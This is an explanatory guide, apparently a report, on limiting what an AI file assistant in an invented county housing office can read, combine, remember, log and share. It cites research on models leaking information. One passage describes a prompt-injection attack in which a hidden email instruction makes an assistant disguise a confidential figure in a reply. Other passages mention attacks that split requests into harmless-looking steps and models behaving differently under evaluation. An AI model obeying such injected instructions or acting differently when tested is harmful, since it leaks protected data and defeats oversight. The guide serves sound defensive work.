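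A better argument for using the model is that some rules depend on what the words mean. The clerk may read an ordinary intake form and tell the landlord what needs repairing, but may not reveal who complained. Software can remove the tenant's name but cannot easily recognise that "the family with the new baby on the top floor" identifies the tenant just as well. File permissions do not help, because the clerk needs the form to do the job.

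Models do not reliably withhold information from people who should not receive it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 invented office tasks in which an agent had to send information to someone. The agent could read all the material, but the recipient should receive only part of it. In a negotiation, for example, the other side should not learn the sender's walk-away price. The models disclosed something they should have withheld in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 27.8%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the information the recipient needed, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

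The choice therefore depends on whether the office can decide what to withhold before anyone asks. It knows that the clerk may not read sealed complaints, so software should enforce that rule. It cannot know in advance which details in a letter to the landlord would identify a tenant, so the assistant can write a draft and a second model can flag details that might do so, but the clerk should decide what to send. The clerk is allowed to read everything in the draft, so a model's mistake does no harm if the clerk catches it before sending the letter.

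The office can also use file permissions to enforce some rules that would otherwise depend on interpreting what a record says. It could store complainants' names and family details separately from the description of the defect, and give the assistant only the description when it writes to landlords. A model could help sort existing records, with an employee approving who may read each part. Thornton and colleagues suggest a similar division of work but have not tested it.

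If the office wants to train a model on its files, it has to decide on access before training starts, because a permission filter cannot remove what the model has learned. The safest choice is to train only on files that every user of the model may read. The county has little need to train on more sensitive files, since its assistant can retrieve a file when someone with permission asks about it.

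## Answers that combine, store or share what was read

Even if the county ensures that the model receives only files that the person asking may read, the answer can reveal something that person isn't allowed to know by combining information from several files. The answer can also remain available after the person loses permission to read the files, or reach colleagues who never had permission.

### Three permitted files and a protected name

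The office has given the housing inspector a short summary of the sealed complaint about 14 Alder Street, without the tenant's name. According to the summary, the heating has failed and the tenant, who works nights, asked for a visit on a morning straight after a shift. The inspection report dates the visit 10 March and lists the tenants of the building's six flats. The office also keeps the county's road crew rota with its procedures, so that staff know whom to call at night. The rota shows nine people who finished a shift that morning.

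The inspector is allowed to read all three files, and only one name appears in both the report and the rota. If the inspector asks who could open the door for a second visit, the assistant might suggest the tenant who had just come off a night shift on 10 March. That would identify the informant, even though the assistant never opened the sealed complaint. The inspector could have worked this out by hand, but few people would think of comparing an inspection report with a road crew rota.

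In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents make such connections without being asked. They built pairs of ten-person tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. In some pairs the clues were times and places, such as when people started work or entered a restricted area. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis of those tables, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% of cases and GPT-5 in 25%. When the user asked for anyone who was in both tables, the figures were 85% and 90%.

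Each of these figures comes from only 20 pairs, and ten-row tables are easier to match than a county's files. But in a larger test, GPT-5 tried to find one person's record among the anonymous film ratings of 1,000 people, using four of that person's ratings with errors added. It succeeded 95% of the time.

Across all types of clue, an instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's identifications during ordinary analysis from 77% to 7%, with little loss of usefulness. When the user asked about a named person, the instruction cut identifications from 98% to 3%, but Claude's score for completing the task fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

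### Older versions of the problem

Under Executive Order 13526, published by govinfo, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals alone. US rules call this classification by compilation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, a document can be classified as a whole even if every paragraph is marked unclassified, and it must include instructions on when the parts become classified in combination. An official with the authority to classify decides whether a compilation is classified, but an assistant creates a new compilation every time someone asks a question, and the user reads it before any official could review it.

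Someone can sometimes work out confidential information by combining answers they are allowed to see, which database researchers call the inference problem. Dorothy Denning and Jan Schlorer give the example of an engineering department with one female professor. Anyone who knows the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can find her salary by subtraction.

The same method works on the fixed report that gives the county's clerk average waiting times without giving access to the inspection reports, if the clerk can choose which addresses it covers. Suppose ten inspections, including the one at 14 Alder Street, had an average wait of 12 days, or 120 days in total. Without 14 Alder Street, the other nine had an average of 11 days, or 99 in total. The wait at 14 Alder Street was therefore 21 days, and anyone who knows the inspection date can work out the day the informant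 complained. Requiring at least five inspections in every report wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are larger than that. The office could instead fix the groups, for example by publishing one average per district each quarter.

*Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a project at the University of California, Davis, looked for such attempts by auditing users' queries and the results. It didn't try to catch them all, because the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

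These methods don't transfer easily to AI assistants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that database research assumes a fixed set of data and statistical queries, while an agent combines changing material from many tools by reasoning in ordinary language. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the problem formally. A user may read files d₁ to dⱼ, and the agent combines them into a result:

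r = f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ)

The intersection rule for user, tool and task checks access to each document, but not whether the user may see the answer produced from those documents. The paper calls this problem unsolved in general. It cites an attack that split requests into steps that looked harmless but together broke the security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

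In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined response. They gave this as an example of what might change when an agent gains access to new tools. NIST hasn't yet published an answer.

The county can still prevent the cases it can foresee. Whoever writes the summary of a sealed complaint can leave out the tenant's working hours. Limiting the assistant to the case open on the inspector's screen would exclude the rota, although the inspector could ask about the rota separately and combine the answers. *Authorization Architectures* therefore argues that limits should apply to what a user learns over time, as well as to each tool. That would be hard to enforce, because the software would have to work out what the user could infer from every earlier answer.

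### What a summary inherits from its sources

Suppose the assistant summarises the 40 Mill Court complaints for the clerk, who saves the summary in a personal folder. The next day the clerk moves to the permits counter and loses access to intake forms, but can still open the summary and share it with anyone. The original conversation may also remain in the clerk's mailbox.

A derived document must usually take the strictest restrictions among its sources. Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who summarises classified material to carry its markings forward. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the new document takes the highest classification level and the longest duration of any source, and must list its sources. If one source is Confidential until 2040 and another is Secret until 2032, the summary is Secret until 2040, which is stricter than either.

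Classification levels run from low to high, but the county's roles don't. For the county, the equivalent rule is that only people who may read every source may read the summary:

readers(summary) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

The inspector could read a summary of an intake form and the inspection report that followed, but the clerk could not. The rule doesn't solve the problem of combination, because the inspector may read all three files that identify the informant and so could also read a summary that names the informant.

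The federal rules also cover material that resembles an assistant's output. If software can't determine the right marking for the result of a database query, the result by default gets the highest level in the database, with a warning. A saved chat needs a marking that reflects everything in it. Staff should destroy classified working papers when they no longer need them, and treat any kept for more than 180 days like finished documents. The county's files aren't classified, but it could also set a time limit for deleting saved chats and drafts, as far as its record-keeping duties allow.

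### How labels pass to new documents

Microsoft applies the strictest-source rule to sensitivity labels. When Copilot creates a document from labelled files, the document gets the label with the highest priority. That label replaces any lower label already on the document, even one an employee chose by hand, but never a higher one. If Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the document is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

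The documentation also lists cases where this doesn't work:

| Source | What happens |
|---|---|
| An unlabelled file in a labelled site or team | The file doesn't take the label of the site or team, so it has none to pass on |
| Labelled Teams meetings and chats | Copilot doesn't recognise the label |
| Data brought in from outside Microsoft 365 | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise its labels or encryption |
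| A file encrypted for readers whom its author chose | The label doesn't pass on, and the user can't put the text in a new document |

The encrypted file is safe because its text stays where it is. In the other cases, text can end up in a new document without the protection its source had.

Inheriting one label can also be too lenient. Suppose the county has one label that encrypts files for payroll staff and a higher-priority label that encrypts them for investigators. A document based on both kinds of file would get only the investigators' label, so every investigator could read the payroll details. Under the readers rule, only someone with both roles could open the document.

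### The cost of restricting too much

If every document takes the strictest restriction among its sources, restrictions spread. Suppose 2% of an office's files are restricted, and each summary draws on 20 files at random. Each summary then has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of drawing on at least one restricted file. A report written from five such summaries has an 87% chance of being restricted, even if it uses nothing from the restricted files. Staff who can't open ordinary reports will ask for wider roles or paste the text into unlabelled documents.

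The strictest-source rule would also have kept the inspector from learning about the heating at 14 Alder Street, because the summary came from a sealed complaint. Somebody had to decide that the defect could be released without the name. The rule therefore works better as a default that a responsible official can relax than as an absolute limit. The assistant shouldn't decide to relax it, because models often misjudge what to withhold.

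The US government has tried to limit the same problem. Under Executive Order 13526, people who write from classified sources must, where practicable, put classified material in a separate addendum if it makes up only a small part of the document, so that the rest can circulate. They must also have training at least every two years that emphasises avoiding over-classification. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. An assistant could follow the addendum rule by first writing the part based on unrestricted files, then putting everything else in a separate document with its own list of permitted readers.

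### What the assistant remembers

Some assistants keep notes, usually called memory, from earlier conversations and give them to the model in later ones. These notes are derived documents too, but users may not know they exist.

Suppose the employee with both the payroll and clerk roles asks on Friday about the pay of a colleague named Garcia, and the assistant saves a note. On Monday, with only the clerk role active, the employee asks about a tenant named Garcia. The permission filter blocks the personnel record, but the note may still reveal the colleague's salary. To prevent this, the assistant could store each note's sources with it and, before using the note, check that the employee may read all of them in the current session.

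Memory causes further trouble when an assistant speaks in a group. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 562 invented workplace chats. The assistant spoke for one employee and had notes that included both something private, such as an illness, and useful facts, such as when the employee could work. A colleague then asked a question that a careless assistant might answer by revealing the private information.

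For one comparison, the researchers told the models who should not learn the private information:

| Model | Leaks when one person would see the reply | Leaks when the group would see it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41% | 63% |

Without that warning, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of group chats and Gemini in 39%. Strict privacy instructions reduced both to about 9%, but the share of GPT-5.5's answers that used the employee's needs or preferences fell from 82% to 66%. The chats were synthetic and another model judged the leaks, so the rates may differ in a real office. Ruzzetti and colleagues also found that the strongest models often leaked information even when their answers to separate questions showed they could tell who should receive it.

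### When several people see the answer

It is safer to choose the files according to everyone who will see the answer. If U₁ to Uₙ are the permissions of the n people in a conversation, the rule for one user becomes:

E = U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ ∩ T ∩ S

The clerk and the inspector have 1,000 referred intake forms and 100 office procedures in common. Before the limits for tool and task, the assistant can therefore use these numbers of files:

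| Who will see the answer | Files the assistant can use |
|---|---|
| The clerk | 4,000 |
| The inspector | 2,500 |
| The clerk and the inspector | 1,100 |
| The clerk, the inspector and a payroll officer | 100 |

When the clerk and the inspector discuss the Mill Court case in one conversation, the assistant can use only the 40 intake forms. If the inspector needs the five inspection reports, the assistant can answer in a private window.

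Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in Teams channels, which are group conversations. According to Microsoft, it checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it could summarise files that some members can't open. It warns the person asking, and administrators can turn it off, but data loss prevention rules can't stop it from summarising labelled files. If the county's inspector asked it about Mill Court in a channel that included the clerk, the clerk could read what the inspection reports said.

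People may also join a conversation later and read its history. The assistant can't check their access when it writes an answer, so the office should either check that new members are allowed to read the sources of earlier answers or start a new conversation when the group changes.

### The study of participant-aware access control

In *Position*, a September 2025 paper, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues argue that AI systems should always check the permissions of everyone involved. Their main example is an email assistant that searches Alice's mailbox for useful information when she asks it to draft a reply to Bob. Bob can't read her mailbox, but he can send her an email with a hidden instruction.

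In their demonstration, the instruction makes the assistant look up a confidential figure and disguise it as an ordinary detail in the reply. Alice reads the draft, notices nothing wrong and sends it. They describe a similar leak in shared documents, where one author plants an instruction and the assistant later draws on another author's private files. They don't report how often the attacks succeed. Still, the example shows a weakness in having the clerk approve every outgoing email, because the clerk can only catch leaks visible in the text.

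Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, an assistant writing Alice's reply to Bob may use a file only if both of them may read it. If Alice copies in Charlie, he must have access too. In a shared document, the rule covers everyone who can read the document. When a file fails the check, an assistant that shows Alice a draft must ask for her explicit consent to use the file, while one that sends emails by itself must leave the file out. Bhatt and colleagues prefer this rule to scanning messages for hidden instructions, because scanners miss some attacks and an honest request can look the same as a malicious one.

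The rule is strict when the recipient is a member of the public. The landlord of Mill Court can't open any of the county's internal files, so without consent the assistant couldn't use the inspection report to write to him about repairs. The county would need consent for nearly every letter to the public.

The inspector's consent also isn't enough to release a county file, because the inspector doesn't own it the way Alice owns the sensitive information in her private mailbox, which Bhatt and colleagues assume she should control. Permission to read a complaint doesn't include permission to give it to the landlord. The county would have to decide which records each role may release and to whom. For example, it could let inspectors send a building's owner the list of defects. The assistant could then ask for consent only for releases the county allows.

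### Models trained on restricted files

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on an organisation's own files. A person may use the resulting model only if they may read every file used to train it. They argue that filters on the model's answers aren't enough, because a filter can't tell which training file an answer came from. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can affect a model, doesn't solve the problem either, because a confidential policy may be spread over many related documents, and hiding all of them would make the model much less useful.

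Training on more files therefore leaves fewer people who may use the model. Bhatt and colleagues look for a group of people and a set of files such that everyone in the group may read every file in the set, which mathematicians call a biclique. One way to choose is to multiply the number of people by the number of files. Suppose the county has eight clerks and ten inspectors:

| Who may use the model | Training files | People × files |
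|---|---|---|
| 8 clerks | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 inspectors | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| All 18 | 1,100 | 19,800 |

By this measure the county would train a model for the clerks, although a model for all 18 might be more useful. Finding the best combination is slow in a large organisation. Bhatt and colleagues therefore take each distinct access list, collect every file that all the people on it may read, and add anyone else who may read all those files. Microsoft used an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets organisations train models on their own data.

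In a conversation with several people, the system may use only a model that all of them are cleared for. If there is none, for example because one of them works for another organisation, it has to use a general model that was not trained on private data.

Access lists also change after training, a problem Bhatt and colleagues leave for future work. If the county sealed one of the 4,000 files, their principle would bar all eight clerks from the model until the county retrained it without that file. With a search index, the county would only have to update the file's access list or remove its passages.

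## Logging, testing and withdrawing access

An office can set up all these limits and still not know whether they work. If the permission filter fails, the clerk gets a helpful answer and has no reason to suspect that part of it came from a sealed complaint. The county therefore has to record what the assistant reads and regularly test whether it stays within each role's permissions.

### What a log entry should contain

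AU-3, a control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, covers the content of logs. The compliance page *AU-3* from Tarleton State University, a public university in Texas, lists six things that each log entry must establish: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people, programs or files involved.

An AI assistant makes the last of these harder, because one question involves two identities and often many files. Suppose the landlord of 14 Alder Street calls, and the clerk asks the assistant why the county inspected the building. The search index is out of date and wrongly returns the sealed complaint, so the assistant requests that file from the file store. The file store's entry depends on how the assistant logs in:

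| Field | Service account | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:12 | 14:06:12 |
| Person | none | intake-clerk-07 |
| Tool | file-assistant | file-assistant |
| Active role | none | intake clerk |
| Request | read | read, for question 5512 |
| File | complaint 0214, version 3 | complaint 0214, version 3 |
| Decision | allowed | refused |
| Rule applied | the assistant may read all files | intake clerks may not read sealed complaints |

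With the service account, the assistant gets the complaint, and the log entry doesn't show who asked for it. An investigator could compare the entry's time with the assistant's own record of questions, but couldn't tell whose question it was if six people had asked one in the same few seconds. With delegation, the entry identifies the clerk and the tool, and shows that the file store refused the request.

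The question number links all the entries that one question produces. The log should include every file whose text reached the model, even if the answer doesn't cite it. If the assistant gives the model passages from 14 files and cites only two, any of the other 12 could have supplied a name. The log should also include refusals, because a clerk who gets refusals at 30 addresses in an hour may be looking for informants.

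Each log entry needs to record the staff member's role and the access rule as they were at the time. If a clerk changes jobs in May, someone investigating a March entry in June can't rely on the clerk's current role to explain it.

A log can reveal personal information, especially if it records what people typed, according to NIST's notes on AU-3 as STIGViewer reproduces them. For example, a clerk may type a tenant's name and illness into a question. The county could keep the full questions in a separate store that few people can open, and put only the question number in the main log. The log doesn't need the text of the files either, since a file number and version are enough to find it.

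Logs can also increase the number of files demanded in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) discusses the law firm Redgrave's concern that the other side in a case could demand, as possibly relevant, files that the log shows Copilot opened for a user, even briefly. That is a good reason to limit what the assistant opens. A less complete log would avoid some of these demands, but the county would then be unable to find out who had seen an informant's name.

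### Gaps in the log

An office can't assume that its supplier's log is complete. According to heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months*, Microsoft fixed a fault in August 2025 that had left some of Copilot's file reads out of the audit log, but told the person who reported the fault that it did not plan to inform customers. When Office 365 for IT Pros checked after the fix, the log named the files.

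Logging may fail again after it has been fixed. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents had failed to log some administrative actions, including changes to how agents were shared. Microsoft corrected this by early October 2025, but logging became unreliable again for two of the four kinds of event that Datadog had reported, and was still unreliable in March 2026. In the county, a gap like this could leave no record of an investigator sharing an agent with the inspectors.

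Log entries can also go unnoticed. Microsoft warns that sign-ins by agents now appear in its existing logs under new type names, which customers' older monitoring rules don't recognise. An office with alerts for unusual sign-ins may have to extend them to cover its assistant.

If staff ask 500 questions a day and each draws on 14 files, the log grows by 7,000 entries a day. Nobody will read them all, so software has to pick out the ones that matter, such as an entry showing that a sealed complaint was opened for someone other than an investigator. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners says that logs of agents are often long and repetitive. It recommends that agents be unable to change the logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

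### Audit and records duties

On 22 May 2026, the White House budget office issued new logging rules for US federal agencies in a memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). Logs must show which identity performed an operation, which items it accessed, changed or destroyed, and which actions changed anyone's privileges. Agencies must keep the logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The rules cover systems that companies run for an agency, which would include a rented AI assistant, but they don't cover national security systems.

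The memo isn't entirely consistent. The "Advanced" level on its progress scale, which agencies must reach within 320 days of the publication of technical guidance, requires only three months of searchable logs. The memo replaces rules from 2021. Vought writes that parts of those rules, such as keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use, proved impractical or too expensive for most agencies.

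The memo has no separate requirements for logging AI assistants. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the federal security controls to AI, with planned versions for assistants and for agents, but NIST was still developing them in October 2026. Until NIST finishes, agencies have to work out how a control such as AU-3 applies when an assistant opens 14 files to answer one question.

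The federal rules don't bind the county, but it could use them as a guide. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA, the US cyber security agency, published the technical guidance in August 2026 and encouraged other government organisations to compare their plans with it. CISA warns that a log can be useless in an investigation if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or contains only summaries.

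Public records law creates a separate duty that covers conversations with the assistant as well as the log. For federal agencies, whether this material counts as a record depends on what staff do with it. In its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, the US National Archives (NARA) states that using an AI tool doesn't by itself create a federal record. An employee's early research questions are probably not records if nobody saves, shares or relies on them. An agency's log of staff activity isn't automatically a record either, but it becomes one if the agency captures part of it to investigate an employee.

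Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) states that both the question a user asks an AI tool and the tool's answer are public records if they relate to public business. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission tells agencies to keep records made with AI for as long as similar records made without it.

In King County, Washington, Copilot Chat keeps conversations for 30 days, on the assumption that most have only short-term use (*Records Management Guidance Generative AI*, 2026). But the county has to keep communications with the public about complaints for three years. An employee who uses the assistant for something the county must keep longer has to copy the relevant questions and answers into another record before the 30 days are up, because they can't be retrieved afterward.

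If the invented county had the same setting and learned of a leak after six weeks, investigators would no longer have the conversation unless someone had saved it. They would have to rely on the log alone to find out which files the assistant had read and for whom. King County's records are also subject to public disclosure, so an office under similar rules would have to check a saved conversation for protected names before releasing it.

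### Testing each role

To test the assistant, the county can create one account with only the intake clerk's role and another with only the housing inspector's. It shouldn't use an administrator's account, because that account may be able to open everything.

The tester then adds dummy files to the real file store, ten of each kind. Each file has an address that doesn't exist, a hidden marking that keeps it out of statistics, and an invented name that appears nowhere else. If that name turns up in an answer, the tester knows which file it came from.

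| Dummy files | Clerk's account | Inspector's account |
|---|---|---|
| Intake forms not referred for inspection | should answer | should not |
| Intake forms referred for inspection | should answer | should answer |
| Inspection reports | should not | should answer |
| Sealed complaints | should not | should not |
| Personnel records | should not | should not |

The test needs both files that each account may read and files that it may not, because an assistant can pass for the wrong reason. If the indexing program has skipped the dummy inspection reports, the clerk's account can't get anything from them, but neither can the inspector's, which exposes the mistake. No clerk or inspector may read sealed complaints or personnel records, so the tester also needs an investigator's account and a payroll officer's account to confirm that the assistant can find those files.

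Some questions should be ordinary, such as "What do we have on this address?" Others should approach the protected fact indirectly. The tester could ask who would be at home to let an inspector in, how many people have complained about a building, or which files the assistant used for its last answer. Five questions about each file would give 300 trials in which the assistant should withhold something and 200 in which it should answer.

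Two rates summarise the results:

leak rate = forbidden trials in which protected information reached the model or the user / all forbidden trials

wrongful refusal rate = permitted trials in which the assistant failed to give the information / all permitted trials

The first rate counts a leak even if the model kept the information out of its answer, because the permission filter had already failed. The tester can find such cases by searching the log, and the search also tests whether the log is complete. The second rate is necessary because an assistant that refused every question would never leak anything. If the assistant leaked in none of the 300 forbidden trials but failed to answer in 18 of the 200 permitted ones, its wrongful refusal rate would be 9%, and staff might start looking for ways around it.

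The county should repeat the test whenever it changes the roles, the index or the connections to other systems, and whenever the supplier changes the model. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that an agent may respond differently to the same prompt, and that some models behave differently during evaluation. This is another reason to rely on a permission filter, which applies the same rule whether or not the model detects a test.

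### What a test with no leaks proves

Suppose the assistant leaks in none of the 300 forbidden trials. Its true leak rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An assistant that leaks 1% of the time would therefore pass this test about once in 20 attempts. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, which is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. For large n it is close to 3 divided by n:

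| Trials without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A leak rate of 1% may be too high. If staff asked 50 questions a day that might turn up a protected file, there would be one leak every two days on average.

The 300 trials are also not fully independent. An account's five questions about a dummy file all depend on the same access list, so they will probably all pass if the list is right and may all fail if it is wrong. The trials cover only 60 forbidden combinations of an account and a file, so as a test of access lists they are closer to 60 trials, with an upper bound of about 5%. Even that bound may be too low for real files, because the tester has just created the dummy files with care, while staff have been saving and sharing the real ones for years.

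The county can check real access lists more thoroughly with ordinary software than by questioning the assistant. The software can list every file the assistant could retrieve for the clerk and compare the list with the policy. Under the intersection rule, the list should contain 3,200 files. Before the county corrected the clerk's access, the list would have contained 10,840, because the assistant was also approved for the 7,400 building permits and 240 inspection reports that the clerk could open by mistake. No set of dummy files would have revealed this error. Test questions are still useful for finding faults in the software that uses the lists, such as a program that follows links without checking them.

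If a test finds a leak, the county should find the cause, fix it, and start again from zero. If the leak came from a wrong rule, everyone with that role could repeat it, so even one leak in 300 may be more serious than the low rate suggests.

### When someone changes jobs or leaves

Suppose the clerk moves to the permits counter on Monday at 09:00. To end the clerk's access to intake forms, the county has to do more than change the role:

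1. **Change the role.** An administrator removes the intake role before adding the permits role. If the administrator only adds the new one, the clerk keeps both.
2. **End sessions and revoke tokens.** The clerk may have signed in at 08:55 with the old role active. The administrator ends that session and cancels its tokens, including any that the assistant obtained from them.
3. **Update the index.** If any passages list the clerk by name, the indexing program removes it immediately, without waiting for the midnight refresh.
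4. **Deal with saved chats.** The clerk's supervisor moves any conversations and summaries that the office must keep to a folder that belongs to the intake team. The office deletes the rest when its records rules allow. The assistant's stored notes need the same treatment.
5. **Reassign or stop scheduled agents.** The clerk may have set up an agent that summarises new complaints every Monday. If the intake team still needs it, another clerk takes it over and authorises it again with their own permissions.
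6. **Test the result.** The clerk asks about a dummy intake form and a dummy building permit. The assistant should find only the permit.

When an employee leaves, the administrator first disables the account. Tokens already issued may still work, so the administrator also has to cancel them. A former employee who knew a program's password or key could keep using it, so the county has to replace it too.

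Agents are easy to overlook because they may keep running after their creator has left. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register of approved agents with those that are running. Expiry dates on delegations also help, because a forgotten agent will eventually stop working even if nobody finds it.

The county should not delete everything on an employee's last day, because some of the conversations in the employee's mailbox may be records that it has to preserve. The State of Indiana's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* warns that many AI systems have no easy way to retain records, so staff may have to save them elsewhere. The county should save any such conversations before it deletes the mailbox, and should give access to the saved copies only to people who may read the files that the conversations draw on.

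The next day, an administrator can search the log for anything the assistant did on the former employee's behalf after the account closed, and should find nothing. This check would be impossible if the assistant used a service account.

### When to ask a person

When a task needs access that nobody has approved in advance, the assistant could ask a person to approve it. That person may notice something unusual that no rule covers, and takes responsibility for the decision. But NIST's August post warns that an agent which asks too often teaches people to click "allow" without thinking, to keep the work moving. It compares this with an attack in which criminals send someone so many sign-in requests that the person eventually approves one. Once approval becomes a habit, an approval in the log is no longer evidence that anyone considered the action.

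If the assistant asked the clerk before opening each file, the requests would achieve very little, because the clerk is already allowed to read those files. With 20 questions a day and 14 files for each, the clerk would get 280 requests a day. At ten seconds each, they would take 47 minutes, and few clerks would still be reading them by the afternoon.

Asking the clerk about files outside the role would be worse, because the clerk has no authority to approve that access. The software should refuse, and the clerk can send a request to the person responsible for the records. That leaves a small number of decisions that merit a prompt:

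| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read a file within the limits for user, tool and task | the software, without a prompt |
| Open a sealed complaint for someone who normally may not | the person responsible for those records |
| Send a letter to a landlord | the clerk, after seeing the full text and the recipient |
| Delete a record | a supervisor |
| Let an agent keep access after the task ends | the person responsible for the records |

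The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly suggests classifying actions by their likely harm and how easily someone can reverse them. An assistant does little harm by opening one more permitted intake form, but no one can take back a letter that names an informant once it has been sent.

NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions in advance. The clerk could approve a plan to read the 40 Mill Court complaints and draft a letter about repairs, and the software would stop the assistant if it tried anything else. The clerk would then have one request worth reading instead of many small ones. They would still have to approve the finished letter separately, because they can't judge its wording until the assistant has written it.

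The county can check whether its approval prompts work. If a supervisor has approved all of the last 400 requests, in about two seconds each, the approvals are probably a formality. The county could occasionally include a harmless test request that the supervisor should refuse, such as one to delete a dummy record. If the supervisor approves it, the county should cut the number of prompts before it adds any more.
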